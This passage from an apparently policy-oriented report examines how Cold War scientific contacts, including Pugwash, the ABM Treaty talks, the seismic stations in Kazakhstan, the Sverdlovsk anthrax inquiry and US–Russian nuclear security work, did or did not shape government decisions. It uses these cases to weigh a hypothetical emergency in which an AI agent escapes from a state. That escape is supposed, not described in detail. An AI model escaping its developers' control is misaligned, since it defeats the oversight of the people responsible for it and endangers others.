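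When the American negotiators arrived in Moscow that month, the geophysicist Frank Press telephoned the Soviet colleagues he knew, and every one of them was out of town or unavailable. Press took this to mean that there would be no ban on underground tests, and he went home within two days. He had learned something useful from their absence, but the episode also suggests that the second link was weak, since friendships between scientists were no help if the Soviet government didn't want its scientists to talk.

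### Messages to Hanoi

The United States and North Vietnam had no diplomatic relations, and hundreds of outsiders tried to start talks between them during the Vietnam War. One attempt began at a Pugwash meeting in Paris in June 1967. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor who had advised the US government on the war, talked with two Frenchmen, the biologist Herbert Marcovich and Raymond Aubrac, a former member of the Resistance. Ho Chi Minh, North Vietnam's president, had stayed at Aubrac's home near Paris for several weeks in 1946 and become godfather to his daughter. The Frenchmen were willing to carry messages to Hanoi, and American officials code-named the channel PENNSYLVANIA.

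The historian Robert Brigham describes what followed in *A Lost Chance for Peace in Vietnam*. President Johnson expected nothing from the contact and agreed to it only because Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, kept pressing him. Marcovich and Aubrac arrived in Hanoi on 24 July. Prime Minister Pham Van Dong told them that North Vietnam couldn't negotiate while American aircraft were bombing it, but that talks could begin immediately if the bombing stopped. He added that Washington needn't announce the halt publicly. An unannounced halt would have spared Johnson a political problem at home.

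Kissinger met the two men again on 17 and 18 August with an American offer. The United States would stop bombing if this would lead promptly to productive discussions and if North Vietnam would not take advantage of the halt. Marcovich and Aubrac thought the second "if" sounded too conditional. They suggested a phrase that Kissinger translated as "with the understanding that", and the State Department approved it by 18 August, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The two men knew the other side and noticed a word that might have put it off, which is the kind of help the crisis argument relies on.

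Johnson also agreed to stop bombing around Hanoi for ten days from 24 August, when the Frenchmen planned to return. But on 18 August, the day the State Department settled the wording, he approved heavier bombing. Bad weather had delayed earlier raids, and after it cleared on 20 August, American aircraft flew more than 200 sorties in one day, more than on any previous day of the war. North Vietnam accused Johnson of using the promised pause to hide an escalation, and it wouldn't let the Frenchmen return. They passed messages through its representative in Paris until he stopped seeing them in October.

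The ten-day pause was the part of the message most likely to convince Hanoi, because it would have required Johnson to give something up. The raids made it unconvincing. Hanoi could believe that Aubrac was honest and still conclude that the offer he carried was false.

The channel might not have worked even without the raids. Brigham argues that the raids strengthened leaders in Hanoi who opposed any negotiations. But North Vietnam wanted the bombing to stop before it would talk, while Washington wanted assurances before it would stop bombing. *International Peace Initiatives* (2024) calls this a "Catch-22" and notes that the North Vietnamese evidence is still incomplete, which makes it hard to know how serious Dong was. McNamara later said that the Americans had been "clumsy", but that perhaps there had been no real opening anyway. Johnson made the terms offered through the channel public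 in a speech in San Antonio in September 1967, and Pugwash History's *McNamara on Pugwash Role in Vietnam* (2009) reports that McNamara regarded them as the foundation for the talks that opened in Paris the following May.

### The channels that leaders relied on

The missile crisis ended mainly through letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev and private meetings between Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. On 27 October Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the American missiles would leave Turkey within a few months, as long as Moscow kept this secret. The next day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw his missiles from Cuba, although historians disagree about how much the secret promise influenced him.

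The two men had not known each other long, since Dobrynin had come to Washington only that spring. Soviet diplomats had also earned little trust. In his *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 25, 1962*, the president complained of assurances "both publicly and privately" that no offensive weapons were going to Cuba. Dobrynin had given such assurances himself, and he later wrote that Moscow had not told him about the missiles.

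The Americans kept using Dobrynin because he could get a message to Khrushchev and bring back an answer that committed the Soviet government. Robert Kennedy could likewise speak for the president. On 29 October Dobrynin tried to give him a written draft of the agreement, and Kennedy sharply rejected it the next day, according to an article on Russian archives from Latin American Studies. The promise about Turkey therefore depended on the president's word, which no scientist could give.

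The table sets this channel beside the private contacts.

| Contact | Did the tie exist beforehand? | Did anyone use it? | Did the recipient believe the message? | Did it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth meeting at Andover, October 1962 | Yes, the meetings began in 1960 | Yes, by Cousins's account | Both leaders replied | No sign that it did |
| Pugwash, October 1962 | Yes, the meetings began in 1957 | Rotblat planned a meeting that never took place | Both governments approved the meeting, by Rotblat's account | No sign that it did |
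| Private talks on inspections, winter 1962–63 | Yes | Yes, perhaps without meaning to send a message | Yes, but the figure was wrong | It made agreement harder, though nobody knows by how much |
| Cousins's journeys, December 1962 and April 1963 | Partly, through Dartmouth | Yes | Khrushchev accepted the explanation | It probably helped to revive the talks |
| PENNSYLVANIA, 1967 | Yes, Aubrac had known Ho since 1946 | Yes | Hanoi took it seriously until the August raids | Not in 1967, but perhaps in 1968 |
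| Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin, October 1962 | Only for a few months | Yes | Yes, despite earlier false assurances | Probably |

Cousins's journeys are the best evidence that private contacts helped, but they took months, and Kennedy personally encouraged them. In the one week when nuclear war seemed close, leaders had quicker ways to reach each other. PENNSYLVANIA went further than the Pugwash contacts of 1962 partly because Washington had no ambassador in Hanoi. Even then, the connection depended equally on Pugwash and on Aubrac's friendship with Ho, which had nothing to do with technical work.

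Technical knowledge would have mattered more if one of these emergencies had been an accident like the one at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in 1986. Kennedy already had photographs of the missiles in Cuba, and Johnson knew what his aircraft were doing. In the invented emergency, State B can't tell whether it is under attack until someone explains how the escaped agent works. The Cold War cases are therefore a poor guide to how much B would gain from knowing A's engineers, though a better one to whether those engineers would know what their own government was about to do.

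### Memoirs and missing records

Many of the claims about these contacts come from people who took part in them. Wittner's account of the conversations between Cousins and Khrushchev draws on Cousins's memoir. A memorandum by Secretary of State Rusk confirms that Cousins gave him a detailed report of the December visit, but its account of the visit also comes from Cousins.

Participants have sometimes given conflicting accounts of the same conversation. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American journalist, John Scali, discussed a possible settlement with a Soviet intelligence officer, Aleksandr Feklisov. Years later, each said the other had proposed it, according to an article on KGB records from Latin American Studies.

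Organisations can also exaggerate. A 1978 Pugwash brochure said that French scientists had conveyed American "terms for terminating the war" to Hanoi. Marcovich and Aubrac corrected this in a letter that Pugwash (1979) printed in its newsletter. They said they had carried a Pugwash proposal, agreed on by scientists from four countries, to stop the escalation, and that it "could not be anything else". They added that Kissinger might have checked beforehand that Washington would accept it. Brigham, by contrast, writes that they presented the Johnson administration's own proposal. Hanoi may have been as unsure as historians are about whose proposal it was.

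Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, give two more reasons why Pugwash's influence is hard to measure: many relevant records remain classified, and its members worked informally. They think Pugwash probably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly. Such evidence better supports an influence on slow work, such as preparation for the 1972 treaty on missile defences, than on decisions that leaders must make in hours.

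Gaps in the record could mislead in either direction. A scientist who quietly passed on a useful warning may have left nothing in writing. But contacts that nobody thought to use are even less likely to have been recorded, so the known cases probably make it seem likelier than it was that someone would use a tie in an emergency. Rotblat's calls in October 1962 should be easier to check than most, because officials in two capitals would have had to approve the London meeting. In 2009 Pugwash History was still calling for a search of both countries' archives for the evidence.

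## When did governments act on what their scientists had agreed?

Scientists have more time to win over a government during treaty talks than in a week like the missile crisis. The best-known case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Anti-ballistic missiles destroy incoming missiles. The treaty let each country use them to defend only its capital and one field of its long-range missiles, and in 1974 the two governments cut this to one site each. Almost everyone else in both countries would have no protection from a nuclear attack. American scientists had been urging their Soviet colleagues to support limits on missile defence since 1964.

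### An idea that Moscow rejected

American opponents of missile defence thought it would intensify the arms race, because a country facing new interceptors could build more missiles to overwhelm them. They already worried that defences would tempt each side to fire first in a crisis.

Moscow heard the case against large missile defences from American officials and scientists at about the same time. On 16 January 1964 William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, told Ambassador Dobrynin over lunch that both countries could give up these defences, which would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) quotes Dobrynin's recollection of the lunch. Early that year Jack Ruina, an American engineer, argued for a ban on missile defences at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India.

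The Soviet Union had already started building interceptors around Moscow. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, later recalled that his side hadn't thought Ruina's proposal worth analysing. They assumed nobody could ban defensive weapons without dealing with offensive ones. They also couldn't imagine justifying such a ban to a public that remembered the destruction of the Second World War.

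The Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, gave much the same answer when he met President Johnson in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Johnson wanted a date for talks on missile defence. Kosygin replied that offensive weapons caused far more of the world's tension. Over lunch Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, proposed limits on both, but Kosygin kept objecting as if the Americans wanted to limit defences alone. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* (Read, 1967) records that he was "still shocked" by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. Two days later Kosygin said that the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first.

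Kosygin was partly rejecting a proposal that Washington was no longer making. Either he still didn't understand the American position after three years of official and private contact, or he found it convenient to act as if he didn't.

### Three days at the House of Scientists

That autumn Millionshchikov invited a small group of Americans, led by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, to Moscow. They belonged to a joint study group on disarmament that had grown out of Pugwash. Doty (1967) wrote to McNamara that his Soviet contacts said Kosygin had cleared the meeting. They had also told him that official talks probably couldn't start before the 1968 presidential election, but that scientists could begin at once. Doty admitted that he couldn't be sure how his channel connected to decision-makers in Moscow.

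American officials briefed the group on 5 December. Nearly all the specialists on the Soviet Union at the briefing thought the most useful result would be getting Moscow into official talks, according to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967). Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, wanted no formal link between the scientists and the American embassy, and advised them to find their own interpreter. When the scientists offered to carry some American seismic data to Moscow, he said the government should deliver it first.

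The meeting ran from 28 to 30 December 1967. The seven Americans included Henry Kissinger and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser. One of the Soviet delegates, Aleksandr Shchukin, was a lieutenant general and deputy head of the commission that oversaw the weapons industry. Several other men sat at the back and said nothing. According to the National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow*, they included a first deputy defence minister, a General Staff officer, a Foreign Ministry official and a KGB colonel. Soviet officials therefore heard the American argument directly, without relying on their scientists to relay it.

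The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' minutes, *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967), give an unusually full account of how the scientists argued. Doty began by regretting that the two sides had had little contact for three years. Ruina said that Soviet interceptors had pushed the United States into putting several warheads on each missile. Anatoly Blagonravov, a Soviet engineer, disagreed. He said that engineers would go on making missiles more accurate whatever the other side built, though he granted that defences might affect how many missiles a country wanted.

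The Soviet delegates were most pleased that the Americans would now discuss offensive and defensive weapons together. Millionshchikov welcomed this as a shift in American views. In the paper they had brought, the Americans acknowledged that they had earlier proposed to ban defences, while the Soviet side had preferred to treat both together. At this meeting the Americans moved towards the Soviet position at least as visibly as the Soviets moved towards theirs. They were also following their own government, since McNamara had made the same offer at Glassboro.

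The scientists ended with a list of questions to study but no proposal. Millionshchikov said it was too early to take even the questions to his government. If he recommended them to a Soviet leader, he would be "examined as if he were a student", and he didn't yet have the answers. His colleague Aleksandr Vinogradov complained that "not one Pugwash proposal had been implemented".

### Who changed Moscow's mind?

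Less than five years later the Soviet government signed the treaty. In *Communicators in the Cold War*, Kubbig (1996) gives the scientists much of the credit. He argues that they radically changed the Soviet leadership's position on missile defence, and that Moscow adopted an American approach to arms control that had been alien to it. In his view, the large Pugwash conferences couldn't have done this without the smaller study group, which lasted for years, raised the subject at the right moment and looked for interests that both sides shared.

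Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, came to a similar conclusion in his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*, after working in Soviet archives. He argues that American scientists persuaded influential Soviet colleagues in repeated private conversations, and that those colleagues had ways to reach Brezhnev and Kosygin. When official arms talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, the chief Soviet negotiator did express concern that missile defences were destabilising. But historians have found very little record of what any scientist told a Soviet leader.

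It is also hard to say when the scientists themselves changed their minds. Evangelista dates Millionshchikov's change of mind to 1964, based on the accounts of two Americans who met him before and after it. Yet in December 1967 Millionshchikov was still congratulating the Americans on changing their minds, though he may have chosen his words with the KGB colonel in mind. In September 1972 he drafted a report for the Soviet Academy of Sciences that traced six treaties, including the ABM Treaty, to Pugwash proposals. But Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, point out that he was trying to justify continued government support for the group, which gave him a reason to credit Pugwash generously.

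The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, reached the American view without going to Pugwash. The state had never let him attend a meeting there. In July 1967, a month after Glassboro, he wrote privately to the Soviet leadership urging it to accept a joint halt to missile defences, but it refused.

Soviet leaders may simply have decided that their interceptors didn't work. In August 1970 the CIA reported that Moscow had greatly scaled back the defences around its capital, probably because it recognised that a determined attack would get through. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) includes the report among other declassified records of the negotiations. If Soviet leaders had already lost faith in the technology, they gave up little by signing the ABM Treaty, and in return they stopped the United States from building a rival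 system.

The treaty owed a good deal to an American miscalculation. Nixon wanted a missile defence system called Safeguard, but in August 1969 it survived in the Senate only because the vice president broke a tie. In April 1970 American negotiators offered to limit defences to the two capitals. Burr thinks that Nixon and Kissinger may have expected the Soviets to refuse, and that a refusal would have helped them get money from Congress for more sites. The Soviet delegation was interested and confirmed in August that it would accept. After that, the White House found it hard to argue for anything much larger.

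Kissinger, by then Nixon's national security adviser, had sat through all three days in Moscow in 1967. He understood the scientists' argument but drew the opposite conclusion. In May 1969 he told Nixon that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest", because it would leave the Soviet Union better able to strike back.

Kissinger also ran a back channel with Dobrynin, and in early 1970 he used it to indicate that Washington might accept a limited agreement. In May 1971 the two governments announced that they would concentrate on a treaty about defences and agree on some limits on offensive weapons alongside it. Burr considers the channel significant but argues that it could not have replaced the delegations, which negotiated the treaty word by word.

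The official talks explain the terms and timing better than the scientists' meetings do. The talks are less helpful in explaining why Moscow was ready to accept such low limits in 1970, before the hard bargaining had begun. The scientists may have helped by making the American reasoning familiar in Moscow before American negotiators presented it, which would have made it easier for Soviet leaders to accept a proposal that already suited them. There is no good evidence that the scientists could have persuaded Soviet leaders who wanted to keep their interceptors.

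### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The dispute over inspections that had blocked a complete nuclear test ban in 1963 was still unresolved in 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. President Reagan declined, and his officials argued, among other things, that nobody could be sure of detecting small underground Soviet tests.

On 28 May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main nuclear test site. Within about six weeks American seismologists had instruments running in Kazakhstan, around 200 kilometres from the test site near Semipalatinsk.

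They had no Soviet nuclear tests to record because Gorbachev's halt was still in force, so they measured earthquakes and background noise. They found that the sites were quiet and that the local rock carried high-frequency vibrations well, both of which make a small explosion easier to detect. In September 1987 Soviet engineers set off chemical explosions of ten and twenty tons for the stations to record.

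Those sizes mattered because a country can hide a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, which may weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 70. A one-kiloton bomb, equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT, would then look like an explosion of about 14 tons. Instruments that can detect a 14-ton blast leave little room for cheating, though seismologists would still have to distinguish the test from an ordinary mine blast.

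Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy and an adviser to Gorbachev, made this possible. He obtained Gorbachev's consent despite objections from the military. At the military's insistence, however, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during each test when the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The stations therefore never monitored a Soviet nuclear explosion, though they did show what monitoring could do.

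Spencer (2007), in *Pugwash and the Bomb*, credits the project with showing that scientists could verify a test ban. In 1988 official teams from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 the two governments agreed on detailed rules for checking an older treaty that limited the size of underground tests. It is hard to say how much of this the NRDC brought about, since Gorbachev was already looking for ways to show he would accept inspection. But a government clearly acted on what scientists had agreed, and did so quickly. In 1963 the Soviet Union had refused to allow more than three inspections a year, and now it let foreigners live beside their instruments in a region it had long kept closed.

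The US government was much less influenced. The House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests, but dropped the demand in October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik. American testing continued until 1992.

### Why scientists got further in Moscow

Evangelista attributes this difference to how the two states were organised. In the Soviet Union a handful of people made the important decisions, and most citizens had no way to reach them. But once a scientist had convinced them, no parliament, newspaper or voter could block the policy. American scientists could get a hearing much more easily, but so could generals, arms manufacturers and members of Congress, and a president who agreed with the scientists still had to win over some of the others. In a 1995 article Evangelista called this "the paradox of state strength".

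Spencer writes in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023) that Soviet leaders respected scientists enough to give them privileged access. Under Stalin, for example, the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa wrote to Vyacheslav Molotov, one of the most powerful men in the country, asking for the release of an imprisoned colleague, Lev Landau. Landau was free within days, according to Spencer.

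American scientists could meet with the president and still be overruled. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) lists Wiesner, Kistiakowsky and other past and present science advisers as attending President Johnson's meeting on missile defence that day. Wiesner had advised the government against building a system, but that September McNamara announced that the United States would build one.

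Evangelista's argument fits Velikhov's success particularly well. It fits the ABM Treaty less well, because American scientists did have influence there, through the public and Congress, even when the president ignored their advice. Several of them campaigned openly against Safeguard, and technical doubts about the system were one reason Congress never fully funded it.

Access to Soviet leaders didn't guarantee success either. Sakharov's 1967 letter failed, and so did the letter Kapitsa wrote on Sakharov's behalf in 1980 to Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB. Since historians are more likely to study the letters that worked, the Soviet system may look more open to persuasion than it was. Influence that depends on one leader can also disappear with that leader. Spencer reports that after the Soviet Union broke up, new Russian participants in Pugwash had less effect on their government than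 earlier ones had.

It is an open question whether the argument applies to China. Evangelista asks whether Chinese scientists have the same privileged access, and whether Chinese leaders could carry out their advice against opposition from the security services. He also notes that unofficial contacts between Americans and Chinese are much more common than Soviet–American ones were, so a meeting of arms control scientists is less special.

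### Delegates under instruction

A government that can turn one scientist's advice into policy can also control which scientists go abroad and what they say there. The Soviet government barred some of the scientists invited to Pugwash from attending. Spencer writes that an "interpreter" accompanied those who went and openly monitored, and sometimes altered, their remarks. Kapitsa attended only one Pugwash meeting in the first ten years. A few delegates spoke boldly anyway, including the physicist Lev Artsimovich, who came to oppose missile defences.

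Other governments also controlled their scientists' participation. Evangelista and colleagues describe how the Chinese government controlled its delegation, and how Communist Party control prevented Czechoslovak scientists from taking part independently. In the early 1960s the US State Department forbade some government advisers to pursue separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Doty assured McNamara that his group had always kept Washington closely informed. But an American could break with the government without much risk. Wiesner wrote an article in a popular magazine attacking the decision to build missile defences, then went to Moscow and told the Soviets about the article.

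A delegation controlled in this way can still be useful. If delegates may say only what their government permits, their statements are a fair guide to what it permits, and the Americans in 1967 were there partly to find that out. The danger is that listeners will mistake an instructed delegate's statement for independent confirmation of the official one.

The treatment of scientists could also end the contacts. In January 1980 the Soviet authorities sent Sakharov into internal exile in Gorky after he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan. The next month the US National Academy of Sciences suspended its joint seminars with the Soviet Academy for six months, although individual exchanges continued. The seminars didn't resume until the mid-1980s. Thousands of Western scientists also pledged to boycott Soviet exchanges over the treatment of Sakharov and other persecuted colleagues.

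This time the scientists themselves suspended meetings, and they had a reasonable case. If meetings had continued, the Soviet Academy might have concluded that it could persecute a colleague without consequences. But the suspension came just as relations between the nuclear powers were getting worse. To limit the damage, the National Academy set up a separate committee on arms control, which began meeting Soviet counterparts in 1981. Contact on the most dangerous subject therefore continued, while much of the ordinary scientific work around it stopped.

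### The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American intelligence suspected that the bacteria had leaked from a military laboratory. If so, the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat.

In April 1988 a group of Soviet doctors came to the United States and told American scientists, at the National Academy and elsewhere, that contaminated feed had infected livestock and that people had eaten the meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons in 1969, found the account plausible.

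Meselson later did more than anyone to disprove the bad-meat explanation. In May 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, said that the military had caused the outbreak, and Meselson took a team to the city that June and again in 1993. They interviewed victims' families and worked out where each person had been, day by day. Their results, published in *Science* in 1994, showed that on Monday 2 April 1979 most of the victims had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from a military compound to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind that day had blown in exactly that direction, and bad meat could not have produced such a pattern.

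Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples from the KGB. In 1993 they described 42 autopsies. All 42 victims had severe damage to the lymph nodes in the chest, a sign of breathing in the spores. In 39 cases the infection had also spread through the blood and damaged the stomach or intestines, which had made the meat story easier to believe.

It isn't clear how much each of the visiting doctors knew. But the Soviet government would have sent doctors with this story whether it was true or false, so hearing it from them should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of whether it was true. Permission to go to Sverdlovsk and ask questions could have changed that estimate, but no American team got it until 1992.

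The Soviet weapons programme was much larger than one laboratory, and leading scientists had helped to create it. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, an internationally known biochemist, urged the Soviet leadership to use new genetic methods to develop weapons. He became a vice-president of the Soviet Academy in 1974. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation whose institutes also did ordinary research. The West learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of those institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

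Millionshchikov's 1972 list of treaties that owed something to Pugwash included the Biological Weapons Convention. Within two years the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat, which ran a secret biological weapons program. Millionshchikov, who died in 1973, may have known nothing about it. Western biologists who judged Soviet intentions by the colleagues they met were relying on people who either didn't know about the program or couldn't talk about it.

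### What a colleague can vouch for

Brezhnev and Gorbachev each acted on an idea that scientists had worked on together and that served a goal he already had. Brezhnev wanted to hold back an American weapons system, and Gorbachev wanted to show that a test ban could work. Leaders seem most likely to act on scientists' agreement when it gives them a workable way to do what they were already inclined to do, and when someone like Velikhov can explain it to them in person.

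The seismic stations also didn't require anyone to trust Velikhov, since an American who thought he was a propagandist could still read the instruments. At the National Academy in 1988, the Soviet doctors asked their hosts to believe them about a city the hosts couldn't visit. The Americans relied on the doctors' standing as medical experts instead of evidence, which made their trust exploitable. A good reputation among colleagues shows that a scientist is competent, and perhaps honest about whatever he or she is free to discuss, but not what the state has hidden from that scientist.

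Sverdlovsk also resembles the hypothetical emergency, in which an AI agent escapes from State A, more closely than any Cold War treaty does. There was a real accident, a rival suspected something worse, and scientists delivered the explanation. The truth took 13 years to come out because it would have exposed a banned weapons programme. State A's official can be honest on the telephone because A has only carelessness to admit. If the agent had come from a secret military project, A's engineers might have said just as fluently that it came from a company's test. State B could check what they said about how to block the agent, much as the Americans could check a seismogram, but it could not check in a similar way where the agent came from.

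## What did nuclear safety and security cooperation leave behind for later emergencies?

Nuclear-armed states have good reason to help their rivals prevent accidents, since a stolen or misfired warhead is dangerous whoever built it. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that whether they give this help depends on how complicated the technology is. A government can share a simple safety device by describing the idea and letting the rival's engineers build their own. Sharing a complex device requires tacit knowledge, so specialists from the two countries have to spend time working together. Governments hesitate to allow this between strangers, because a conversation about protecting a warhead can easily turn into one about how to build it.

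Ding's main example, like RAND's, is the permissive action link, which keeps a nuclear weapon locked until someone enters the right code. The first American versions, in the early 1960s, were little more than combination locks. Later ones sit deep inside the weapon, so a thief would have to take it apart to get around them. An engineer needs to know a great deal about the warhead to install one.

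Ding compares four cases. In the 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks on its nuclear weapons, and sharing the idea was enough. After the Cold War, American and Russian specialists worked together on more complicated protections. In the other two cases, Washington refused to share the locks with China in the 1990s and with Pakistan after 2001, although it badly wanted both arsenals to be secure. Both Ding and RAND attribute much of the difference to earlier contact between specialists.

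The Chinese had first asked for the locks by 1982. That year, Siegfried Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. His hosts let him walk through the tunnels and take rock samples home, and they asked for help with the locks, known as permissive action links. Officials at the US Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't allow it. That reading was debatable, since the treaty mainly forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to get them, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964.

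Contact had made the Chinese willing to ask for help with the locks, which supports part of Ding's argument, but it didn't help Agnew persuade Washington. By 1994 Los Alamos staff suspected that China had got that help from Russia instead. Governments that get on well also allow more contact, and four cases are too few to separate the effect of contact from that of good relations.

### From a test site to a secret city

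The best evidence that routine technical work can prepare rivals for an emergency comes from the last years of the Cold War. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to check compliance, so the US Senate still hadn't ratified the treaty by the mid-1980s. By then about 160 accusations of cheating were on file in Geneva, according to the recollections of Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, in Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996).

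The Americans wanted to measure each explosion with a cable lowered into a second hole near the bomb. The speed of the shock wave along the cable showed how powerful the explosion was. This was more accurate than reading seismic waves thousands of kilometres away, but it meant letting foreign weapons scientists onto the test site. In 1987 the two governments decided to settle the argument by trying out the measurements together, once in each country, in what they called the Joint Verification Experiment.

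Twenty Americans flew to the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk in January 1988 to prepare for two nuclear tests, becoming the first Americans to set foot on a Soviet test site. The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second near Semipalatinsk in September. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* put the cost of the Nevada test at $25 million and described the Americans' surprise at how well the teams worked together. The Soviets had let the Americans bring their own drilling rig to Semipalatinsk and bore the hole to American specifications. The results helped the governments agree on how to check compliance with the treaty, which entered into force in December 1990.

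Viktor Mikhailov led the Soviet technical team in Nevada. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes him as saying that the main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists", rather than the measurements. In 1990, during technical talks in Moscow, he spontaneously invited American scientists to visit Sarov, the closed city where Soviet scientists had built their first atomic bomb. By 1992 he was Russia's minister of atomic energy, so someone the Americans had got to know at the test sites now ran the whole Russian nuclear complex.

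Contact without official permission had achieved much less. Max Fowler of Los Alamos had known since 1965 of Alexander Pavlovskii's work on extremely strong magnetic fields. They met in 1982 and became friends, although Fowler said each was also trying to get information out of the other. In 1989 Pavlovskii sent Fowler a letter proposing a joint research programme. Fowler took it back to Los Alamos but had no way to reply.

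Hecker had a similar problem after the 1990 visit (Hecker, 2017). The Russians had proposed joint projects and invited the American laboratory directors, but he made little progress in Washington until the Soviet Union began to collapse in the second half of 1991. President George H. W. Bush then worried that unpaid Soviet weapons scientists might take their knowledge elsewhere, and his energy secretary, James Watkins, approved an exchange of visits.

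The directors of the two Russian weapons laboratories visited Livermore, the other American design laboratory, on 10 and 11 February 1992 and Los Alamos from 12 to 14 February. Hecker and Livermore's director, John Nuckolls, landed in Sarov on 23 February and went on to the second closed city, Snezhinsk, on the 27th. There the two sides spent a day listing what they wanted to do together, including keeping warheads safe during dismantlement, keeping nuclear material from terrorists and setting up joint mechanisms for emergencies. Hecker heard that White House staff declared the document non-existent and threw it away. Watkins allowed cooperation only in basic science.

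### Securing the material

Russia's nuclear complex was short of money. In the month of the directors' visits, Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific head at Snezhinsk and another participant in the 1988 experiment, asked the US secretary of state for funds to keep his staff in Russia and working on peaceful projects. Some of them could barely feed their families, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Soviet Nuclear Lab Seeks U.S. Aid*.

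In November 1991, after a failed coup in Moscow, Congress authorised what became known as the Nunn–Lugar programme to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Its funding grew from $400 million a year to more than $1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012). The laboratory directors hadn't yet met when Congress acted, so their friendships can't explain its decision, but may have made the money more useful.

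The United States tried to secure Russian nuclear material through two programmes at once, which allows a rough comparison. One, from 1993, worked through governments. The other, from April 1994, let American laboratories deal directly with Russian ones. Los Alamos Science reported that the official efforts to safeguard material were difficult at first, while the scientists' own collaboration progressed steadily and became the basis for work to secure it across the Russian nuclear complex.

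Los Alamos was praising its own programme, and *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes more modest results. In 1994 and 1995 the laboratories spent $14 million, improved controls at two small research reactors and began supplying several Russian defence sites with monitors that let guards detect anyone carrying material out. Still, getting into defence sites at all was a considerable achievement. In 1996 the United States extended its help to every known site that held weapons-usable material outside weapons.

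The work took many years. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) reports that by February 2001 the Department of Energy had spent about $601 million, and complete or partial security systems protected 192 of 603 metric tons of material, just under a third. Russian specialists who knew what their government would accept helped the work progress. One of them vetted projects at an international centre in Moscow that funded weapons scientists. In *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), edited by Hecker, he recalls that he could tell immediately which projects were possible. He considered work on warhead safety important and not too sensitive.

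In 2003, however, more than a decade after the directors' visits, *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a report by American auditors at GAO, found that Russia still refused the access needed to protect a substantial part of its warheads and nuclear material. Many biological sites also remained closed. Scientists who trusted each other could do good work where the state let them in, but they couldn't get access to the other sites.

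This sequence comes closer than any other to showing all four links. Specialists met through routine work, stayed in touch through the collapse of the Soviet Union, and used those ties to deal with a real danger, with their governments' approval and money. But the rivalry had lapsed by the time the danger arose. Russian leaders were asking for American help, and nobody had to decide overnight whether a Russian message was a trick. The danger also lasted for years, which gave the scientists time to revive their discarded proposals.

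By 2017 Hecker was writing that nuclear cooperation had "all but come to an end" as relations between Moscow and Washington soured. American specialists lost access to the Russian sites. A later GAO review, covered by HSToday, found that they had left better equipment and practices behind but now know little about how secure the nuclear material is. The equipment may still prevent theft, but Washington can't use it to find out whether a theft has happened.

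### Chernobyl

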